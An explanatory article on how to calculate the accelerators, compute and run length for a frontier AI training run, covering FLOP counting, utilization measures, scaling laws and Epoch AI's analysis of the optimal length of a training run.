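# How to calculate the number of accelerators a frontier AI training run needs

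## How compute, utilization and time set the number of accelerators

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it does its task well. A language model's first task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and are trained on trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, which developers spread over thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, while Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). A frontier training run, the whole job from start to finish, lasts weeks or months.

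The number of accelerators a run needs is the total work divided by the work that one accelerator gets through in the time allowed:

G = C / (P × U × T)

G is the number of accelerators, and C is the training compute, the total number of operations in the run. P is the peak throughput of one accelerator in operations per second, U is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and T is the run length in seconds. The European Commission (2025) gives the same relation, solved for C, as C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of hardware units, L is the duration and H is the peak speed. The formula appears in guidelines for developers checking whether a model crosses the compute thresholds attached to the EU's AI Act. Elsewhere in the field, N usually means the number of parameters in a model.

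### The quantities and their units

C is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts that step as two FLOP in its methods page, *Estimation*, to match how chipmakers report speed. C grows with model size and the amount of data, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token for a standard language model.

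C covers only one run. A lab uses more compute than this in total because it also runs experiments and evaluations and serves customers. The European Commission's legal count of training compute includes the computation used to privately generate training data, even for samples the developer discarded, but excludes failed experiments and evaluations. The developer may have generated that data months earlier on other machines, so the legal total can exceed the C used to calculate the number of accelerators.

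P is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Datasheets often write this unit as "FLOPS", which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. One TFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s, and one PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

T is the elapsed time in seconds, at 86,400 per day, including any time when the run was stopped. U, the whole-run utilization, is the training compute divided by the compute the accelerators could have done at peak over all of T. Engineers more often quote model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which they measure while training is running. U equals MFU multiplied by the effective training time, which is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes useful progress. A run with an MFU of 42% that makes useful progress 95% of the time has a U of about 40%.

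### A round example

Suppose a lab plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Suppose also that each accelerator peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, utilization is 40%, and the lab allows 100 days.

At 40% utilization, an accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it completes about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the training run's 10²⁶ FLOP by this number gives about 29,000 accelerators.

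A lab that already owns its cluster can rearrange the equation to T = C / (G × P × U) to find how long the run will take. This gives 289 days with 10,000 of the same accelerators and 29 days with 100,000.

Solving the equation for compute gives C = G × P × U × T. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators supplies about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Outsiders use this form when a developer has published its hardware and training time but not its compute. For example, one developer reported that its image model took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. Epoch AI multiplied that by a peak of 125 TFLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilization of 30% to estimate 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

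Clusters often grow during a run. The European Commission advises applying the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and adding up the results. Forty days on 10,000 of the example's accelerators followed by sixty days on 30,000 gives about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter short of the run's target. If a cluster mixes chip types, the Commission averages their peak performance, weighted by the number of each.

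### GPU-hours, and trading chips against time

A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour. The total for a run is G multiplied by the run length in hours, and since G is itself inversely proportional to T, the run length drops out:

GPU-hours = C / (P × U × 3,600)

This formula gives 69.4 million GPU-hours for the round-number example. The lab could use 29,000 accelerators for 100 days, 58,000 for 50 days or 116,000 for 25 days. Halving T doubles G, so the bill stays the same if the lab rents by the hour.

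GPU-hours are a useful intermediate figure because they can be calculated before anyone has settled on a schedule. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training took an estimated 1.728 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming NVIDIA H100s running at 38% of a 1,000 TFLOP/s peak, the paper arrives at about 1.26 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to about 1,750 GPUs running for 30 days, or half as many for 60.

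These calculations assume that utilization, U, stays constant as the cluster grows. NVIDIA has published a benchmark that tests this assumption on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, using H100s and 16-bit arithmetic. The times are for training on one trillion tokens, and the GPU-hours are calculated from them.

| H100 GPUs | Days per trillion tokens | MFU | GPU-hours (calculated) |
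|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 98.11 | 54.85% | 1.356 million |
| 1,152 | 49.34 | 54.54% | 1.364 million |
| 2,304 | 24.81 | 54.23% | 1.372 million |

Using four times as many GPUs increased total GPU-hours by only 1.2%, but the test conditions were favorable. NVIDIA timed 50 training steps and projected the rest, so its estimate in days does not include time lost to breakdowns. It also doubled the global batch (the amount of text the model processes before each parameter update) whenever it doubled the number of GPUs, which kept each chip as busy as before. A lab cannot keep enlarging the batch indefinitely, which is one limit on how much it can speed up training by adding chips.

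### Number formats and peak throughput

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, because shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less memory traffic. BF16, a 16-bit format, is the usual baseline for training. FP8 uses 8 bits, and NVIDIA (2022) describes two versions of it on the H100, one with more precision and one with a wider range. Both need half the storage of a 16-bit format and double the peak throughput. NVFP4 uses 4 bits. To limit the loss of accuracy, NVIDIA attaches a shared scaling factor to every block of 16 values and another to the whole array.

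The number format does not change C, since the European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The format affects P, and usually U as well. When NVIDIA ran its 576-GPU benchmark in FP8 instead of a 16-bit format, the peak doubled, but MFU dropped from 54.85% to 43.6%, so the time fell only from 98 days to 62. Anyone who borrows a utilization figure therefore has to pair it with the peak of the format it was measured in. Combining the 16-bit run's MFU with the FP8 peak would give an estimate of 49 days instead of 62.

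A chip's published peak is its number of processing blocks multiplied by the FLOP each block can perform per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. The fastest version of the H100 has 132 blocks, and Tirumala and Wong (2024), in a presentation on NVIDIA's chips, report that each can perform 2,048 BF16 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. Each step counts as two FLOP, so a peak of 989 TFLOP/s implies about 1.83 billion cycles per second, with every block busy in every cycle.

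The table below gives BF16 peaks for four accelerators, and the number of each that the round example would need.

| Accelerator | Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Peak with sparsity (TFLOP/s) | Needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at U = 0.4 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 275 | no such feature | 105,000 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 624 | 93,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 29,000 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPU in GB200 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 | 12,000 |

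The TPU figure comes from Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation, and Lockwood notes that the chip has no sparsity feature. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet (2021). The dense BF16 figure for the Blackwell GPU follows from two sets of NVIDIA figures. NVIDIA advertises 10 PFLOP/s in BF16 and 20 in FP8 for a unit that holds two of these GPUs, or 5 and 10 per GPU. In a separate comparison of its chips, NVIDIA lists 10 PFLOP/s as the sparse FP8 rate of one Blackwell GPU and 5 as the dense rate. The advertised BF16 rate must therefore also be sparse, and the dense rate is half of it, or 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the same figure.

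### Two ways to miscount

The more common mistake is to use the peak speed with sparsity for P. Some of a trained model's parameters matter so little that engineers can set them to zero. If the zeros fall in a regular pattern, recent NVIDIA chips can skip them and run up to twice as fast. NVIDIA acknowledges that this feature helps more readily in running a finished model than in training one. Frontier training runs do the full, dense arithmetic, so P has to be the dense peak. But NVIDIA's H100 product page lists the sparse figure for BF16, 1,979 TFLOP/s, marked with an asterisk. Using it in the round example gives about 14,600 H100s, half the number the run needs. The same mistake doubles C when calculating compute from GPU-hours.

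The other mistake is to lose track of what counts as one accelerator. A GB200 is a board, which NVIDIA calls a superchip, with two Blackwell GPUs and one CPU. Thirty-six of these boards make a GB200 NVL72 rack, which therefore has 72 GPUs. Each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, joined so closely that NVIDIA counts them as one. An order for "10,000 GB200s" could thus mean 10,000 GPUs or 20,000, depending on whether the speaker is counting GPUs or superchips. The 12,000 Blackwell GPUs in the table are 11,574 before rounding, which is 5,787 superchips or about 161 racks.

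The advertised 10 PFLOP/s counts sparse operations and is the combined speed of two chips. A reader who takes it for the speed of one GPU makes both mistakes and will conclude that 2,900 GPUs are enough, a quarter of the number needed. TPU names can cause a similar miscount, because Google Cloud labels portions of a TPU v4 machine by their number of cores. Each chip has two cores, so a "v4-4096" contains 2,048 chips.

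### Why utilization is always well below 1

The peak assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every cycle, with the chip at its boost clock, and no real run comes close. Data must first reach the arithmetic units from memory. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it must perform about 295 operations on each byte to reach its BF16 peak. The large matrix multiplications in a model can manage this, but many of the smaller steps between them cannot. The accelerators also have to exchange results over a network throughout the run, and NVIDIA attributes the small losses it sees at higher GPU counts mainly to this communication. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again, which takes up chip time but does not count towards C. Breakdowns and restarts also take up time. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large distributed runs at 30 to 50%.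 In the round example, the run would need about 39,000 accelerators at 30% utilization and about 23,000 at 50%.

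## 2020 to 2022: counting training operations and measuring utilization

To use the formula G = C / (P × U × T), a lab must estimate C before training and measure U in a way that is comparable across runs. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and NVIDIA worked out how to do both between 2020 and 2022.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of C comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). It applies to the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers that each multiply it by several large matrices. The entries in those matrices make up nearly all of the model's parameters.

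The forward pass produces the prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP, so the forward pass requires about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

In the backward pass, the chip works back from the prediction error to find how each parameter should change. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two calculations for each matrix. One gives the gradient for the parameters, which is how the error would respond to a small change in each of them. The other gives the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the chip needs to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes as many operations as the forward one, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token.

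The two passes together cost 6N FLOP per token. For a model that trains on D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard check on the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the model's exact size as 174.6 billion parameters and its training data as 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the total in the paper's table. The table uses 3 FLOP per parameter per token for Google's T5 models, because each token passes through only one of a T5 model's two halves.

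N can be calculated from the model's width and number of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters: 4 × width² in the attention step, which relates tokens to one another, and 8 × width² in the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion parameters. Most of its few remaining parameters are in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while most later authors include them. At GPT-3's size, the choice changes C by less than half a percent.

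The 6ND formula ignores many small operations, such as those that rescale numbers between layers. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The totals range from 1% below 6ND to 10% above it. Engineers can also use a tool called a profiler to count operations as a GPU carries them out. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that a profiler's total matched the total from a similarly detailed formula.

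### The attention term

The largest omission from 6ND is the part of the attention step where the model compares each token with the others in the sequence and blends in information from the relevant ones. These calculations multiply the numbers representing tokens by one another, not by parameters, so a count based on N excludes them.

In each layer, comparing one token with every position in the sequence takes 2 × width × sequence length FLOP, and blending the results takes the same again. Tripling the sum to include the backward pass gives, for the whole model:

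attention FLOP per token ≈ 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Dividing this by 6N, with N = 12 × layers × width², gives sequence length / (6 × width). The relative correction is therefore larger for longer sequences and narrower models. GPT-3 used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the correction was 2.8%, and Brown and colleagues left it out.

Llama 3.1 405B, the model in NVIDIA's benchmark, has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. The attention term is 12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192, or about 2.03 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The parameter term is 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so attention adds 8.4%.

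About half of the work of comparing positions is avoidable. A model learning to predict the next token must not use the tokens that follow, so a mask excludes every later position from the comparison. Well-written software can skip most of the masked positions, and if the count leaves them out too, the correction falls to 4.2%. The original count by Kaplan and colleagues also has a factor of 6 where later formulas have 12.

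NVIDIA's published, itemized count for the 405-billion-parameter model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, including the masked positions in attention. Using 6N plus the full attention term gives 2.16 × 10¹⁶. The 0.7% difference arises because NVIDIA's list of matrices implies about 408 billion parameters rather than 405 billion.

The counting rule also changes the reported utilization, because MFU is the required operations divided by the peak. The table applies three rules to NVIDIA's 576-GPU run in 16-bit arithmetic, in which each training step took 17.5 seconds.

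| Counting rule | FLOP per sequence | MFU of the same run |
|---|---|---|
| 6N only (calculated) | 1.99 × 10¹⁶ | 50.3% |
| NVIDIA's count without masked positions (calculated) | 2.09 × 10¹⁶ | 52.8% |
| NVIDIA's full count | 2.17 × 10¹⁶ | 54.85% |

The hardware is equally fast in all three rows, and the calculated number of accelerators is the same as long as C and U follow the same counting rule. Someone who calculates C as 6ND but uses the 54.85% figure for U will order about 8% too few GPUs.

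Developers still disagree on whether to count attention operations. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, includes the full attention term. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves it out because Beam's training masked unrelated documents in the same sequence from each other, which cut attention to about 2% of total operations. GPT-3's training did not use this masking.

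### Choosing N and D for a given budget

A lab that already has its cluster and schedule has a fixed compute budget C and must decide how large a model to train. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any additional compute on making the model larger. They estimated that a lab with ten times the budget should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this approach for two years. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1.

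Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data and picked out the lowest loss (prediction error) achieved at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
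3. They fitted a single equation to all the results: loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

In the equation, E is the error even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added error from having too few parameters, and the third is the added error from having too little data. Minimizing the sum while holding 6ND constant gives the best N for each compute budget.

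By all three methods, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D should grow at about the same rate as compute C increases. The best N rises as C to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. Ten times the compute therefore calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. Doubling both takes four times the compute, and four times the accelerators if the training time stays the same.

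To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The comparison is strong evidence for using fewer parameters and more tokens, although it covers only two large models.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it on a schedule over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines another difference, the treatment of embeddings. Embeddings make up a negligible share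 of GPT-3's parameters but a large share of those in the small models from which Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated.

The Chinchilla result is usually shortened to a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², and so:

N = √(C / 120)

*MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026), a tool for modeling AI hardware, uses the same expression. For the example of 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives about 913 billion parameters and 18.3 trillion tokens. This agrees well with the first method of Hoffmann and colleagues, which estimates that the best budget for a one-trillion-parameter model is 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens.

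Their third method gives a very different answer at this scale. For a budget of 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it yields only 520 billion parameters and 43.5 trillion tokens, or 84 tokens per parameter. The reported range for that method's N exponent is very narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the original data, challenges those confidence intervals. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is also more than 30,000 times the largest in the second experiment, so any exact optimum at this scale is a long extrapolation.

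The exact optimum may matter little. The next table shows three ways to divide 10²⁶ FLOP and the fitted equation's result for each, using the published values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. All figures in the table are calculations.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 20 | 1.804 |
| 500 billion | 33.3 trillion | 67 | 1.800 |
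| 100 billion | 167 trillion | 1,667 | 1.807 |

If the fit holds even roughly, a lab with enough data could train a model one-ninth the size for almost no increase in loss. The smaller model would also take less compute to run, since each token takes about 2N FLOP. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers go far beyond it to get models that need less compute to run. *UberWeb* (2026) lists an extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B, at 36 trillion training tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter.

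To a first approximation, none of this changes the number of accelerators, since all three models in the table take 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Model and hardware utilization

Before 2022, different developers' utilization figures were hard to compare, mostly because of recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, so the chips carry out about 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N.

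Those extra 2N operations keep the chips busy without moving the training forward. Google's paper on PaLM (2022), a language model with 540 billion parameters, introduced model FLOPs utilization to leave them out. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* defines MFU as the observed throughput, for example in tokens per second, divided by the throughput the system would reach at 100% of its peak. Written out with the PaLM paper's operation count, as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives it, that is:

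MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12 × layers × width × sequence length) / (G × P)

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) has the same denominator as model FLOPs utilization (MFU) but counts every operation the chips carry out, including recomputation. With full recomputation, MFU is about three-quarters of HFU.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) report an HFU of 57.8%, then the highest for a language model at that scale. Google reported an MFU of 46%, so the chips carried out about 26% more operations than the model required.

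If C comes from 6ND, the formula for G needs the 46% utilization figure, not 57.8%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts PaLM's training compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's. At 275 TFLOP/s per chip and 46% utilization, 6,144 chips would need 37 days. Using 57.8% gives 30 days. Both durations are calculated, and any stoppages would lengthen them.

An experiment by Korthikanti and colleagues shows why HFU is a poor guide to speed. The NVIDIA team trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100 GPUs, first with full recomputation and then with a method that recomputes only the parts of the attention step that take a lot of memory but little arithmetic. MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%, and training ran 29% faster. HFU would have slipped from about 56% to 55%, because it counts recomputed operations and full recomputation adds about a third to the total. For the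 round example on A100s, the higher MFU would reduce the number of GPUs from about 88,000 to 68,000.

Older formulas often have recomputation built in. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated training time as, in the notation used here:

T ≈ 8ND / (G × X)

X is the throughput each GPU achieves, counting recomputed operations. For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s at 140 TFLOP/s each, the formula gives 34 days. The 8 and the 140 both include recomputed operations, so replacing only the 8 with a 6 would give 25 days, which is too short. Using C = 6ND requires reducing the throughput to 105 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 34%.

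Google made the same conversion, multiplying the Megatron results by 0.75, and listed them beside other models of the period:

| Model | Hardware | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 | 21% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 A100 | 30% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| Megatron benchmarks | 32 to 3,072 A100 | 32–39% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |

Google notes that PaLM's utilization is not directly comparable with that of the other models, because PaLM's layers run the attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, which makes high utilization easier to reach.

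These figures are enough to estimate the hardware needed for GPT-3's original run. At 21% of a V100's peak of 125 TFLOP/s, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or 4,600 V100s for 30 days. The A100 estimate above is about 830,000 GPU-hours, a quarter as many, because the A100's peak is 2.5 times higher and its utilization in that estimate is 1.6 times higher.

The whole method can be checked against a series of Google benchmarks, in which engineers sized each model to train in about 50 days on the number of tokens Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The largest model had 101 billion parameters and used 2,048 TPU v4 chips, and MFU across the series was 44 to 50%. At 20 tokens per parameter, C for this model is 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the formula gives 50 to 57 days over that range of MFU.

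### What lowers MFU

A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups combine their gradients once per update. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix and must exchange results within every layer. Narayanan and colleagues found that tensor parallelism works well among the eight GPUs of one server, which are connected by very fast links, and poorly between servers. A bad combination of methods could halve throughput even on a fast network.

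Data parallelism reduces utilization much less. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from 280 GPUs to 2,240 by running eight copies of their model, MFU fell only from 56.0% to 54.2%. The location of the chips also affects training speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that network congestion can make a job two to three times slower when servers are assigned at random on a 512-GPU cluster.

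**Pipeline idle time.** Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, and a batch of text passes through the groups in order. Developers split the batch into microbatches so that the groups, called stages, can work at the same time. Some idle time remains because the last stage has to wait for the first microbatch, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. Narayanan and colleagues show that with p stages and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the time spent on useful work.

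NVIDIA's 576-GPU benchmark has nine stages and 63 microbatches, so the idle time would be 12.7% with a simple schedule. The benchmark gives each GPU seven small, separated groups of layers, which divides the idle time by seven, to 1.8%, but requires seven times as much communication between stages. Using more microbatches also reduces idle time, but it requires a larger batch or smaller microbatches, and chips run less efficiently on very small microbatches.

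The small steps between matrix multiplications leave a GPU's arithmetic units idle while data moves to and from memory. Narayanan and colleagues reduced this idle time by fusing several of these steps into one, so that less data had to be moved. They also found that processing more text at a time could raise a GPU's throughput by up to 30%. Dividing matrices among too many chips lowers throughput because each chip's piece is too small to keep it busy.

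Memory and networking help explain why a chip with a higher peak can be slower in practice. The A100's peak is 1.13 times that of the TPU v4, yet Google Cloud found the TPU v4 to be 1.15 to 1.67 times faster with equal numbers of chips. The A100's advertised peak also assumes a clock speed of 1,410 MHz, but power limits held the average to 1,280 MHz in one of Google's tests. Even a benchmark of pure matrix multiplication falls short of the peak. *Democratizing AI* cites an NVIDIA guide in which a GH200, a later chip, sustained 813 TFLOP/s, or 82% of its 989 TFLOP/s peak.

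Uneven load lowers utilization because the model's parameters can't change until every accelerator has finished its share of a batch, so the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. A pipeline stage with more work than the others delays every stage, as does a single slow chip. Published measurements rarely isolate this loss. Janapa Reddi, for instance, combines the variation between fast and slow chips with software delays in one overall efficiency factor.

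Utilization still varies widely from one developer to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%. The developers of the Beam model, training on NVIDIA B300s in 2026, reached 21% in steady running, even after optimizing their software. Their average was 18% including the slow steps after each restart. At 21%, the round-number example would need about 55,000 accelerators instead of 29,000.

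## 2022: the argument that a very long run loses to a later start

The formula G = C / (P × U × T) puts no limit on T. A lab could do the round example's 10²⁶ FLOP with 1,000 accelerators by running them for about eight years (calculated). But chip performance per dollar keeps rising. If it rose by 35% a year, a competitor that waited five years and then spent the same money on newer chips would finish more than a year earlier than the first lab (calculated).

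*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, turned this observation into a formula for the longest run worth doing. It puts the limit at 14 to 15 months and argues that any longer run will lose to one that starts later with better hardware and algorithms.

### Why the best length is 1/g

Suppose a lab has a fixed sum to spend on chips and a fixed date by which training must end. It buys all the chips on the day the run starts and uses them until the deadline. Starting later leaves less time to train but gets the lab better chips for the same money. Sevilla and colleagues call the run length L, which is T from the formula for G, measured in years.

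Their timing model has hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, growing exponentially at a rate g per year. If a dollar will buy a speed of H at the deadline, it buys only H × exp(−gL) at a start L years earlier. The chips then run for L years, so the total compute per dollar is:

F(L) = H × L × exp(−gL)

The slope of this curve shows which way to adjust the start date:

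dF/dL = H × exp(−gL) × (1 − gL)

H and the exponential are always positive, so the sign depends on 1 − gL. The slope is positive when L is less than 1/g, which means a longer run gets more compute, and negative when L is greater. Compute per dollar therefore peaks at:

L = 1/g

Utilization does not affect the answer, as long as it stays the same for every run length, because it multiplies F by a constant.

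Sevilla and colleagues start with g = 0.281 per year for hardware, so waiting a month to start a run gives about 2.3% more speed per dollar. If the end date is fixed, waiting also removes a month of training. That month is only 1.7% of a five-year run, so waiting increases the total compute, but it is 8.3% of a one-year run, where waiting reduces the total. The gain and the loss are equal for a run of about 3.6 years.

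The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so hardware that improves by a factor of 1.35 a year has g = ln 1.35 = 0.30. If better algorithms also reduce the arithmetic needed for a given result, L should maximize effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In that case, g is the sum of the hardware and software rates.

### Adding software and rising budgets

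The 2022 report uses three growth rates. Hardware price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which gives the 0.281 above. For software, the report uses Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Spending grew fastest, at 1.03 per year. This is the growth rate of compute in large training runs, about 1.31 from a doubling time of 6.3 months, minus the hardware rate.

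| What improves while the lab waits | Total rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budget, with chips added during the run | budget cancels out | 3.6 years |
| All three, with chips added during the run | no simple sum | 10.2 months |

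*The longest training run* still recommends in its opening summary that a lab unable to upgrade its hardware train for less than three months. That limit comes from an arithmetic error. The copy on LessWrong, a discussion site, uses 3.84 instead of 1.03 for budget growth in the fourth case, which gives 2.5 months. Epoch AI corrected the calculation in 2023, and the right figure is 6.5 months.

A budget growing at a rate of 1.03 per year nearly triples annually, so a lab that can spend only once has a strong reason to wait. That reason disappears if the lab can start with the money it has and buy more chips as its budget grows. For a run of length L, a slightly later start changes the compute from the first purchase in proportion to (g_H + g_I)L − 1, where g_H is the hardware rate and g_I the budget rate. It also removes purchases the lab would have made during the run, which subtracts g_I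 × L. The budget terms cancel, and setting the net change to zero gives g_H × L = 1, the same condition as for hardware alone.

Software progress brings the budget back in. A lab can add chips in the sixth month, but those chips will mostly follow the training recipe that the lab chose at the start. The faster the budget grows, the more money goes into hardware running an old recipe, so a later start becomes attractive again. Epoch AI added this case in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. With g_S as the software rate, the best length satisfies:

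(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I / (g_I + g_H)²) × (exp((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1

The equation can't be rearranged to isolate L, but solving it numerically gives 10.2 months. That falls between the 6.5 months for a lab that must buy everything at once and the 14.6 months for one whose budget never grows.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy disagreed about how firmly the recipe is fixed. Some pointed out that labs regularly save a half-trained model and could resume it on new chips with improved methods. Another replied that new chips favor models of a different shape, and that a model carried across several changes may never catch up with a fresh one. The example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI's engineers modified it throughout training and then trained a replacement from scratch with the final design. The replacement needed 20% as much training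 as the original and won 98% of its games against it. The engineers could not have skipped the first run, because they needed it to arrive at that design, but the case shows how much an old run can lose by continuing.

### The calculation with newer inputs

In 2025, Epoch AI updated the case with hardware and software. It put algorithmic progress at 3x a year and the improvement in hardware price-performance at 1.35x:

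g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.099 + 0.300 = 1.399 per year

L = 1 / 1.399 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out rising budgets because a lab can, with engineering effort, add newly acquired chips during a run. According to the equation from 2026, adding chips this way only partly removes the effect of budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. Combining this with the 2025 rates for hardware and software gives about 6.4 months (calculated).

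The hardware rate has since risen a little. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. That rate would shorten the 8.6 months only to 8.0 (calculated). Software accounts for nearly four-fifths of g, and estimates of its rate vary much more than estimates of the hardware rate.

The usual evidence comes from comparing AI models of different dates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7x a year. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2022 report with three others, gives a best guess of 10x a year once post-training is included. His 80% interval is 2x to 50x, and he warns that the data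 behind all such estimates are poor.

Other researchers think these estimates overstate what a lab gains by waiting. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. A lab with a fixed budget cannot get those gains just by starting later, so the timing model should use a lower rate of software progress, which makes the optimal run longer. However, the experiments behind this argument used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³ FLOP.

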